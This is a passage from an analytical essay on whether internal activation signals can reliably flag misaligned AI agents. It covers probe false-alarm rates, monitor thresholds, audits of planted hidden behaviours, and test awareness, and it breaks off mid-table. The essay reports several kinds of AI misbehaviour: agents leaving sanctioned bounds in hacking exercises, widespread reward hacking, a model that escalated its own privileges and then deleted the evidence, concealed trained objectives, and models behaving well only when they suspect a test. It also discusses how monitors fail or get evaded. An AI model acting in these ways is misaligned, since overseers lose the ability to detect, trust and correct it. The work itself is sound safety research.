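All 17 were also hacking exercises, so a probe that detected only hacking would score well on them. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cyber activity flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three transcripts it tested, including many from before the model reached the internet, while it was still doing what it had been asked to do. The fair comparison is with runs of the same exercises in which the model stayed within bounds, such as the other 34 that Mythos 5 completed for AISI. A probe that separated those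 from the nine in which it went out of bounds would be detecting something closer to misalignment.

Simulated versions can supply more cases. In 150 runs of a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in 82% of runs and by the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. But in every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Labels from these runs are therefore open to the same doubt as those in MASK.

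Using the assessments themselves as labels also risks what medical researchers call incorporation bias, which means testing a method against labels it helped produce. For example, Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 was less sure than it claimed rests partly on natural language autoencoders, so testing an autoencoder against that judgement would partly compare the method with itself. Researchers can avoid this by settling the labels before anybody looks at the activations.

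A model's behavior can serve as the label for misalignment only after the model has acted. All of the 2026 cases were discovered because a model did something that investigators could find in a transcript. A model that has an unwanted aim but has behaved well so far would provide no case, yet an internal signal would be most useful for that kind of model.

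## How often would an alarm be right?

Even if everyone agreed which runs of an agent were misaligned, a probe could score nearly every misaligned run above nearly every innocent one and still raise mostly false alarms. In the opening example, where 100 of 10,000 cases were deceptive, only 22% of the alarms were correct. One case in a hundred is a high rate of misalignment for a model that a developer has chosen to deploy, and at a lower rate the same probe, with the same threshold, would be right in a smaller share of its alarms.

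### What AUROC leaves out

The error rates came from *AgentDecept*, which gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put them under pressure with things such as official-sounding notices and failing tools. A judge model compared each agent's report with a record of the agent's actions. The probe scored every token of the agent's text, and the highest token score was used for the whole run. The test used 37 runs in which the judge found an outright false claim and 295 in which it didn't.

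The probe's AUROC of 0.979 means it ranked about 98 in 100 pairs of runs correctly, but a monitor has to use a single alarm threshold. With the threshold set so that 1% of innocent turns crossed it, the probe caught 7 of the 37 runs. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% all 37.

AUROC can be high despite this because it is the area under the curve of sensitivity against the false positive rate, plotted for every possible threshold. Thresholds with a false positive rate below 2% take up only 2% of the plot's width, so a detector that caught nothing until its false positive rate reached 2%, and everything from there on, would have an AUROC of 0.98. A developer that monitors very many runs can use only the strictest thresholds, and a detector's performance at those thresholds barely affects its AUROC.

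The sensitivities are also rough estimates. Catching 21 of 37 deceptive runs is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 41% to 71%. Nearly all the evidence also concerns plain falsehoods. When the team added probes for concealment and evasive wording, the number of deceptive runs rose only from 37 to 39, and the combined detector caught 35.9% of them at the 2% threshold.

*Telling FIBS* describes several better probes, trained on about 153,000 transcripts and then tested on agents, some of which were instructed to pursue a hidden side task. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions had 0.977. This small gap understated the probe's advantage at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3,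 a large open model.

The researchers chose that threshold using the same steps they then scored, which tends to make a detector look better than it is, and the 1% again applies to single steps. On a second set of tasks with longer runs, a general question about the agent's conduct produced false positives, so they applied the probes to activations after a more specific question about a hidden side task. Such a question suits a test in which the researchers know what they planted. They also warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

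### One run in a thousand

The share of correct alarms depends on three numbers. If π is the share of runs that are misaligned, then:

positive predictive value = (π × sensitivity) ÷ (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The same formula applies to any detector of rare things. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) uses it for detectors of AI-made images. If 1% of images are AI-made, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 48% of its alarms are right.

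The table shows how many alarms a monitor with the sensitivities from *AgentDecept* would raise over 100,000 agent runs if 100 of them were misaligned. It gives two calculations. The first assumes that the false positive rate applies to a whole run. The second assumes that it applies to each turn, that every run has 20 turns, and that false alarms on different turns are independent.

| False positive rate | Misaligned runs caught | False alarms, rate per run | Correct alarms | Innocent runs flagged, rate per turn | Correct alarms |
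|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% | 18,191 | 0.10% |
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% | 33,206 | 0.17% |
| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% | 64,087 | 0.16% |

At the 2% threshold, the first calculation gives about one correct alarm in 36. The second applies the 2% rate to each turn, as *AgentDecept* did. An innocent run then has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of getting through 20 turns without an alarm, so the monitor flags about a third of innocent runs and only about one alarm in 590 is correct.

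Assuming independence is too pessimistic, though. If an agent spends a whole run on files about fraud, the probe's score will probably be high on many turns, so the false alarms bunch together in fewer runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the limits for a run's false positive rate. If each of *n* turns has a false positive rate of *p*, the run's rate can be as low as *p*, when the alarms all fall in the same runs, or as high as *n* × *p*, when no two fall in the same run. For 20 turns at 2%, the run's rate is between 2% and 40%.

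The results in *AgentDecept* narrow this range. At the 2% threshold, 16 of the 37 falsifying runs scored too low to set off an alarm, so any innocent run above the threshold outranked all 16. An AUROC of 0.979 means that only 2.1% of the pairs of falsifying and innocent runs were in the wrong order. At most about 5% of the innocent runs can therefore have crossed the threshold, provided that the AUROC was calculated over whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 imply. With 5% in place of a third, about 1.2% of alarms would be correct.

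That bound applies to runs that averaged 16 turns. An agent that works overnight may take hundreds, and because a run's score is the probe's highest score during the run, extra turns can raise it but never lower it. A developer would have to measure the rate again on runs as long as its own.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an alarm is correct are the odds that a run was misaligned to begin with, multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate. For the 2% threshold, that ratio is 56.8 ÷ 2, or 28.4, which raises odds of 1 to 999 only to about 1 to 35. *HALLMARK* (2026) shows the effect of this ratio in models that check papers for invented citations. If 2% of citations are false, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's alarms are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer false citations but wrongly flags far fewer real ones, so 9.3% of its alarms are correct.

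For half of the alarms to be correct when one run in a thousand is misaligned, a probe has to flag misaligned runs at about 1,000 times the rate it flags aligned runs. A probe that catches 56.8% of misaligned runs could then flag only about one aligned run in 1,760. Few published tests include enough aligned runs to measure a rate that low.

### How rare is misalignment?

One in a thousand is an assumption, and the true figure depends a lot on what counts as misaligned. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or at most one in about 20,000, set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI's own staff were deliberately provoking the model. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. The monitor reads text and may have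 missed cases.

Anthropic had a similar experience when it looked for more cases like the cybersecurity incidents of 2026. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Internet access is usually innocent, so the first stage wasn't a test of a misalignment detector. But a probe with a 2% false positive rate would have flagged a similar number, about 9.6 million transcripts, and nearly all of those alarms would have been false. Such a probe could have replaced the first stage, but the flagged transcripts would still have needed review.

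Reward hacking is at the other extreme. It occurs when a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three common agent benchmarks. The researchers found a direction in the models' activations by comparing simple, artificial code examples, and checked its meaning by finding the internet text that most strongly activated it. One passage described computers that manufacturers had designed to do well on speed tests and little else. Probes for the signal caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed, and worked on data well outside their training set.

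Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in that result. The share of runs that count as hacking also depends on a broad definition, with examples such as a model recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, or copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem itself. Even so, the base rate makes Goodfire's task much easier. If half of all runs are reward hacking, a probe with the *AgentDecept* error rates would be right in about 97% of its alarms, compared with under 3% if one run in a thousand is misaligned.

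A developer could hardly use such alarms to decide which models to withdraw, because on these figures all three models would qualify for withdrawal. If a commitment instead covered something worse, such as sabotage or a hidden goal, the cases would again be rare.

Rarity also leaves researchers with few examples for training a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) looked for ways to train probes with only one to ten positive examples, using spam and dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark as test cases. Training on hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than matching their number to the few positives, raised sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate by about 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. Adding spam examples written by another model, up to twice the original number, helped about as much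 as doubling the real ones. At ten or twenty times the original number, the probes got worse, apparently because they were learning the other model's style.

These results are encouraging about training, but half of the test cases were positive, so they don't directly show how many alarms would be correct in use. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and that success with it doesn't guarantee success with novel kinds of misalignment. A developer with ten confirmed cases would also struggle to check its probe. If it set all ten aside for testing and the probe detected six, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

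### Turning a score into an alarm

Thresholds cause trouble even for behaviour that isn't rare. Gao lists eight things a developer must settle before a probe's score can count as an alarm. The last column shows how they apply to the overnight coding agent.

| Item | What the developer must settle | Overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the alarm is supposed to detect or predict | A false claim in the summary |
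| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see at the same moment | The agent's messages and actions so far |
| Identity | Which cases are really the same, and so must not be in both training and test data | Repeated attempts at one coding task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | Before the agent submits the summary |
| Unit | What a single alarm counts against | One night's run |
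| Comparator | The rival monitor that the probe has to beat | A second model reading the transcript |
| Calibration | The separate cases and the rule that fix the threshold | Innocent runs of similar length and subject |
| Cost | Delay, review work and losses from stepping in | Engineers' time, and work lost if the agent stops |

Calibration often takes more data than researchers have. A simple rule is to collect scores from *m* innocent units and set the threshold at the highest. If all *m* happen to score low, the threshold will be too lax. The chance that its false positive rate exceeds a tolerated rate *α* is (1 − *α*)ᵐ. To keep this chance below 5% when *α* is 5%, the developer needs 59 innocent units. When *α* is 1%, it needs 299, slightly more than *AgentDecept* had. For the one-in-1,760 rate that would make half of the alarms correct, it needs about 5,300. The units have to be independent,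 so twenty turns from one run don't count as twenty units.

Gao tested monitors in four settings and fixed each threshold before looking at the test results. The clearest failure came in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to hijack an agent. Each case consisted of ten attempts by a small Qwen model at the same task, and the monitor had to predict which attempts would carry out the planted instruction. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. At the threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it raised no alarms at all, so it missed all 38 cases in which an attempt carried out the instruction.

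Two other monitors erred in the opposite direction. Gao had set their thresholds to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, but the rates on the test were 18.7% and 20.0%. For the probe with the 18.7% rate, Gao calculated that so large an overshoot would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases were like the calibration cases, so the two sets evidently differed. A fourth setting, based on web tasks, had only 23 independent innocent units, too few to certify even a 10% threshold, so the monitor had to abstain.

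The choice of unit also changed the results. When Gao counted one attempt per AgentDojo case, a monitor that used only the visible text caught 36% of the bad cases at the 5% setting. With ten attempts per case, it caught 5% of them, partly because each extra innocent attempt adds another chance of a false alarm, which pushes the threshold up.

In the two remaining settings, adding activations to a monitor of visible text helped it catch more cases at strict thresholds. Gao doesn't claim that activation monitors fail in general. The AgentDojo test covered one small model and one kind of attack, and it included 38 bad cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. Even the better monitors caught only 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% threshold, despite AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. None of the four settings met Gao's full standard for a valid alarm.

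### Judging the model instead of the run

A commitment to withdraw a model concerns the model as a whole, so it should not depend on a single run. If the company in the overnight case had promised to act on any alarm, and the probe had a 2% false positive rate per run, a sound model would have about an even chance of triggering the commitment within 35 runs. But the company has thousands of runs from the same model, so it can pool them and test whether the new model sets off the probe more often than models it already has good reason to trust.

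Suppose trusted models set off the alarm in 2% of runs, and the probe again catches 56.8% of misaligned runs. In 100,000 runs of the new model, the company should expect these totals:

| Share of runs misaligned | Expected alarms | Excess over a trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2,055 | 55 |
| 1% | 2,548 | 548 |
| 5% | 4,740 | 2,740 |

The total for a sound model would typically vary by about 44 through chance alone. An excess of 548 is therefore far too large to be luck, even though nearly four in five of the alarms are false. An excess of 55 could easily be luck. With a million runs, the same 0.1% would produce an excess of about 548 against chance variation of about 140, which is unlikely to be luck. The company could then have good evidence about the model without being able to identify any single run as probably misaligned.

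More runs reduce only the effect of chance. In the 0.1% case, the new model's alarm rate is 2.05% instead of 2%, a difference of only 0.05 percentage points. If the new model handled slightly longer tasks, or more tasks about security, its false positive rate could easily rise by that much. The comparison is therefore fair only if both models do the same work.

The probe may also behave differently on the new model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models and applied them unchanged after various updates. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals, but not deception. Compressing a model's weights to save memory did little damage to the probes' performance. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. If a trigger is based on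 alarm rates, a probe that has drifted could produce an excess of alarms on a sound model or hide an excess on a misaligned one.

Realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired Duan's damaged probes without any labels, as it had repaired Dingeto's, but the threshold would still need to be reset on runs with trusted labels. Suppose a developer instead assumed that the new model's ordinary runs were not misaligned, and set the threshold so that 2% of them triggered the alarm. The new model would then look exactly as good as the trusted ones even if some of those runs were misaligned, because the misaligned runs would have helped to set the threshold.

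The interpretation of an alarm rate also depends on which trusted model it is compared with. *AgentDecept* tested nine models under the same kinds of pressure. Among the runs its judge could decide, the judge found deception in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of the 472 for Claude Opus 5. A new model that misled users in 10% of runs would look reassuring compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro but alarming compared with Claude Opus 5. A commitment that refers only to "trusted models" would let the developer choose the comparison after seeing the alarm rate.

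Pooling runs also works only if the probe responds to the particular way a model misbehaves. The 56.8% sensitivity is an average over many falsehoods. If a model misleads people in one way that the probe never detects, its alarm rate will match a trusted model's, however many runs the company collects. A normal alarm rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a raised one is of misbehavior, especially for agents that mislead by leaving things out.

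## Does acting on the signal make things safer?

The company with the overnight agent could know exactly how often its alarms are right and still not know whether it should have them, because that depends on what it does when one goes off. A signal's utility is the difference between the outcome when a developer uses it to decide on a particular action and the outcome when the developer decides without it.

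The definition has to name the action because mistakes cost much more for some actions than for others. After an alarm, an engineer can read the transcript, the system can block the agent's run, and the company can retrain the model or withdraw it. Let *B* be the harm that acting on a correct alarm prevents, and *C* the harm that acting on a false one causes. Acting on alarms does more good than harm if

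share of alarms that are correct > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The values of *B* and *C* below are invented, but the order is realistic.

| Action | *B* | *C* | Share of correct alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer reads the transcript | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| The system blocks the run | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| The company withdraws the model | 1 | 1 | 50% |

On the more favourable calculation, about 2.8% of the *AgentDecept* probe's alarms would be correct if one run in a thousand is misaligned, and 22% if one in a hundred is. The first rate justifies reading transcripts but not blocking runs, and the second justifies both. Neither justifies withdrawing the model, a decision that the company should in any case base on the model's pooled runs.

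*B* includes only harm that the developer wouldn't have prevented without the signal. If an engineer checks every summary each morning, even an accurate alarm about a false summary prevents almost no additional harm. Testing for factor V Leiden failed in the same way, because patients needed the same treatment whatever the result.

Retraining doesn't fit in the table because it can change the signal as well as the model. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found in 2025 that training a model against a detector can make the model honest or teach it to evade the detector. If it learns to evade, the fault remains and the developer can no longer see it.

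### Finding a planted fault

Researchers have mostly studied investigation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much various tools help an AI agent discover a model's hidden behaviours. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 such behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in certain circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

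The team planted each behaviour by training models either on sample conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, either with examples of evasive answers alone or with a stricter method that penalised confessions as well. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

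The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and change its system prompt, and the team gave it one extra tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
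| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Those three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, so they don't need access to activations. Text completion, for example, has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, which may bring out things it learned to hide as an assistant. These tools helped only when paired with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once.

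The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer), and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). On the easiest group of models, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% without a white-box tool to an average of 46.9% with one. There was no such gain on the other groups.

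| How the team planted the behaviour | Concealment training | Average effect of a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Sample conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Invented documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Sample conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Each group has 14 models, so the average effect over all 56 was within half a point of zero. Honesty steering accounts for much of this low average. The other four white-box tools averaged a gain of about 3 points, compared with 22.5 for the best black-box tool. The team tuned its tools on 12 models that all had the milder concealment training, which may have inflated the tools' results in the first two rows. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which rows best resemble a future frontier model that hides its faults.

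An average can also depend heavily on one behaviour. On the easiest group, the agent without extra tools detected a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8 and activation oracles to 14, but two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15. The activation oracles' gain on this one behaviour adds almost 6 points to their average for the group.

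### Why good evidence didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues tested their tools separately from the agent by checking whether each tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't improve the agent's results, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

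Tools also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on these false confessions. It succeeded in 200 of the 896 runs with honesty steering, compared with 318 without. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

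In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for cheating.

A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the team chose it, might close some of this gap. A tool's effect also depends on the fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models for clinical use and had an agent look for them. All three white-box tools helped the agent find racial bias, but steering reduced its recovery of age bias by 0.21. Black-box audits did better on models that mentioned their bias more often in writing, so the white-box tools have the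 most to add on models that don't mention it.

*AuditBench* does not measure how often an investigator would report a fault in a sound model. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for the nine or more that are wrong, so the success rate is a kind of sensitivity. A developer that investigates after a false alarm also needs to know the rate of false findings, because the model it is examining is sound. The false confessions under honesty steering suggest that some tools would make false findings more common.

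### Correcting the model's answer

A developer might try to skip the investigation and use the internal signal to fix the model's behaviour as it happens. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on medical triage, which isn't a test of misalignment but has a clear right answer. They collected 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians judged to need urgent action.

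Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). A linear probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The activations apparently contained information that the model's answers didn't reflect. The researchers then tried several methods of getting this information into the answers.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
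|---|---|---|
| Steering towards correct detections, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| The same steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Replacing activations at one layer, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |

The best method corrected 24% of the misses, for a net gain of 15 cases, and left 64 hazards unflagged. A different model, Steerling-8B, routes its predictions through concepts with medical labels. Changing its hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, so the labels did not help.

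Some of these results are weak evidence about the methods in general. The team trained its sparse autoencoder on only 400 cases, and the autoencoder used an average of 1,455 features per token, far more than the 64 to 256 in the stability experiments by Lim and colleagues. The probe's AUROC may also be inflated, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83 on the combined set.

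The gap between 0.982 and 45% is too large for that to explain all of it. Basu and colleagues take it as a warning to regulators who assume that understanding a model's errors makes it possible to correct them. But they only tried to change the model's own answer. A clinic could instead use the probe to send flagged messages to a nurse, who could act on them even if the model's answer didn't reflect what it represents internally. The probe might then be useful for referral even if it is of little use for correction. An AI company could similarly send the overnight alarm to an engineer without changing the agent's activations.

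### Audits with natural language autoencoders

The best results for internal evidence come from audits that used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the invented study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

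An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents that couldn't search the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found autoencoder descriptions that called this a known bias of reward models.

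This is a real gain on a hard task, though the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The gain also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Autoencoders for a layer two thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but never the motive. The tool also didn't help agents find many more of the odd habits.

The autoencoder's benefit also depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search the whole training set, the autoencoder still raised its success rate. When it could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it usually found them almost at once, and the autoencoder did not help. An outside auditor without access to training data may therefore gain more from such a tool than the developer does.

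The team also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, on slight evidence, that the user was really a Russian speaker. In one case the descriptions showed this inference before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

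In a second case, which could have looked like deception, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to mislead anyone. A separate method supported this by tracing the answer to a calculation the model had done before it called the tool. The internal findings were useful here because they were evidence against treating the model as a liar.

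### Whether the auditors could have guessed

The auditors might have found these explanations without reading activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this by describing the behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which were trained before the explanations were published, and asking for five likely causes. For the calculator, both models ranked the published explanation first in all ten attempts. For the switch of language, Opus 4.1 ranked it first nine times, and Opus 4.5 ranked it in its top three six times.

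An auditor with three candidate causes for a behaviour could use the descriptions to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment to test this. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misread a short function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". It did so in 26 of 30 answers, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

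The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Some copies could also use natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or activation oracles. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, these tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting tested, which is indistinguishable from no change. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

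The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's text stated the causal link in 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the tools do better on planted faults. Narrow training leaves content in the activations that the prompt doesn't account for, such as talk of reward models in a conversation about omelettes, and an auditor can find the fault by looking for such content. Something in the prompt causes an ordinary quirk, so nothing in the activations looks out of place. It's unclear which of these misalignment from general training would resemble, and much of the case for internal evidence depends on the answer.

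The researchers acknowledge that their experiment is only a proxy. It uses questions that anyone can settle by editing the prompt, whereas auditors most want internal evidence on questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model privately suspects it is being tested. They regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar split. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B either an English essay or descriptions of its own activations while reading the essay, and asked for the writer's native language. It usually did better with the descriptions, so the method can reveal information a model has encoded but can't report. But better autoencoders and longer training didn't make the descriptions better at showing that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

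Training an autoencoder for longer could even make it less useful to auditors. All the scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the autoencoders kept getting better at reconstructing activations but became worse at two tasks, dating old books and showing the working behind mathematical answers. A developer that judges its autoencoder by reconstruction alone might therefore train it for too long.

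The method also takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report about 500 tokens of output for each activation, which makes a full reading impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of the activations over a stretch of text. This helped to expose invented facts, because Qwen represented them throughout the false passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because the word mostly showed up at the start of the model's reply. A developer checking a long overnight transcript would therefore have to decide what it was looking for before choosing how to read the activations.

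By late 2026, Anthropic had also used the method on other models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit to give itself more privileges and then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the descriptions characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anyone with the transcript could see the removal, and the descriptions added evidence about its purpose. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that working out why a model did something is one of the jobs he thinks interpretability researchers could do well. A model that puts a security hole in monitoring code may only be confused, and he expects no proper response until somebody makes a rigorous case about what happened and why.

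### Testing a model that suspects a test

Nanda also cites the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a good example of useful work. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model, describes a test of 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. When researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, its rate of misaligned actions rose from 0% to about 8%.

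The researchers chose 14 directions in the activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four were differences between activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a real scenario" and its fictional counterpart. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly led to no misaligned actions.

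The 8% to 9% figure is the highest of 14 results, so it overstates what a typical direction would do. The effect also varied with the test. Suppression produced one or a few misaligned actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in a set about financial crime. Suppression may also have damaged the model's reasoning, or pushed it into taking whatever actions the scenario made available. Anthropic notes that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the result, since recognising a test could remind the model of its principles.

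The experiment was still useful for one purpose. The transcripts already showed that the model suspected tests, so evaluators had reason to distrust its 0% misbehavior rate. Suppression gave them a rough idea of how much the suspicion mattered. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as well aligned as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios. In Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy, this is an effect on diagnostic thinking, because the experiment improved the evaluators' estimate. Showing that it also improved outcomes would require evidence that it changed release decisions for the better.

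The same features were poor at detecting misaligned responses. Using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, the researchers checked whether the natural strength of four features predicted which responses were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. A developer could reasonably use these features to re-run a suspicious test, but would have no reason to trust them as a monitor.

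Using natural language autoencoders to detect test suspicion raises a similar issue. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16% of runs of a destructive coding test and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the supporting experiments don't establish that the model believed it was being tested, because an internal state that registered only how artificial the prompt looked would have responded to them in the same way.

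How much this objection matters depends on the action. An evaluator who wants more realistic tests can use the reading to find artificial ones without knowing whether the model holds a belief, but a company does need to know this before accusing a model of hiding its suspicions. The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

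### A trial of the signal

None of this work randomly assigned auditors to have internal evidence or go without it and then scored their decisions. Medical evaluators would want such a trial where it was feasible, and would rely on a chain of linked studies only where it wasn't. No such trial with human auditors appears to exist, but there have been auditing games. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. With so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the game wasn't designed to show what the teams would have done without their tools.

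In a proper trial, a third party, such as a government institute, would hold a set of models and a sealed list of their faults. Unlike in *AuditBench*, some models would have no known fault. The organisers would randomly assign audit teams to three groups, all with the same hours, transcripts and black-box tools. One group would get nothing else, one would also get the internal signal, and one would also get a sham signal, such as readings from a different transcript.

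The sham group matters because technical material may impress auditors whatever it contains. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes audit reports that cited an average of 3.87 pieces of evidence with black-box material and 10.13 with white-box material. When the researchers shuffled the relevance of the white-box evidence, the reports still cited 9.65 pieces. Without a sham group, researchers could mistake this effect for real insight from the white-box evidence.

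Each team would have to end by recommending an action, such as releasing the model, testing it further, retraining it or withholding it. The number of faults found isn't a good enough measure. Neuroblastoma screening, for example, found many tumours but didn't reduce deaths. The table gives invented results per 1,000 audits, assuming 100 of the models are faulty.

| Group | Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Flags that are correct |
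|---|---|---|---|
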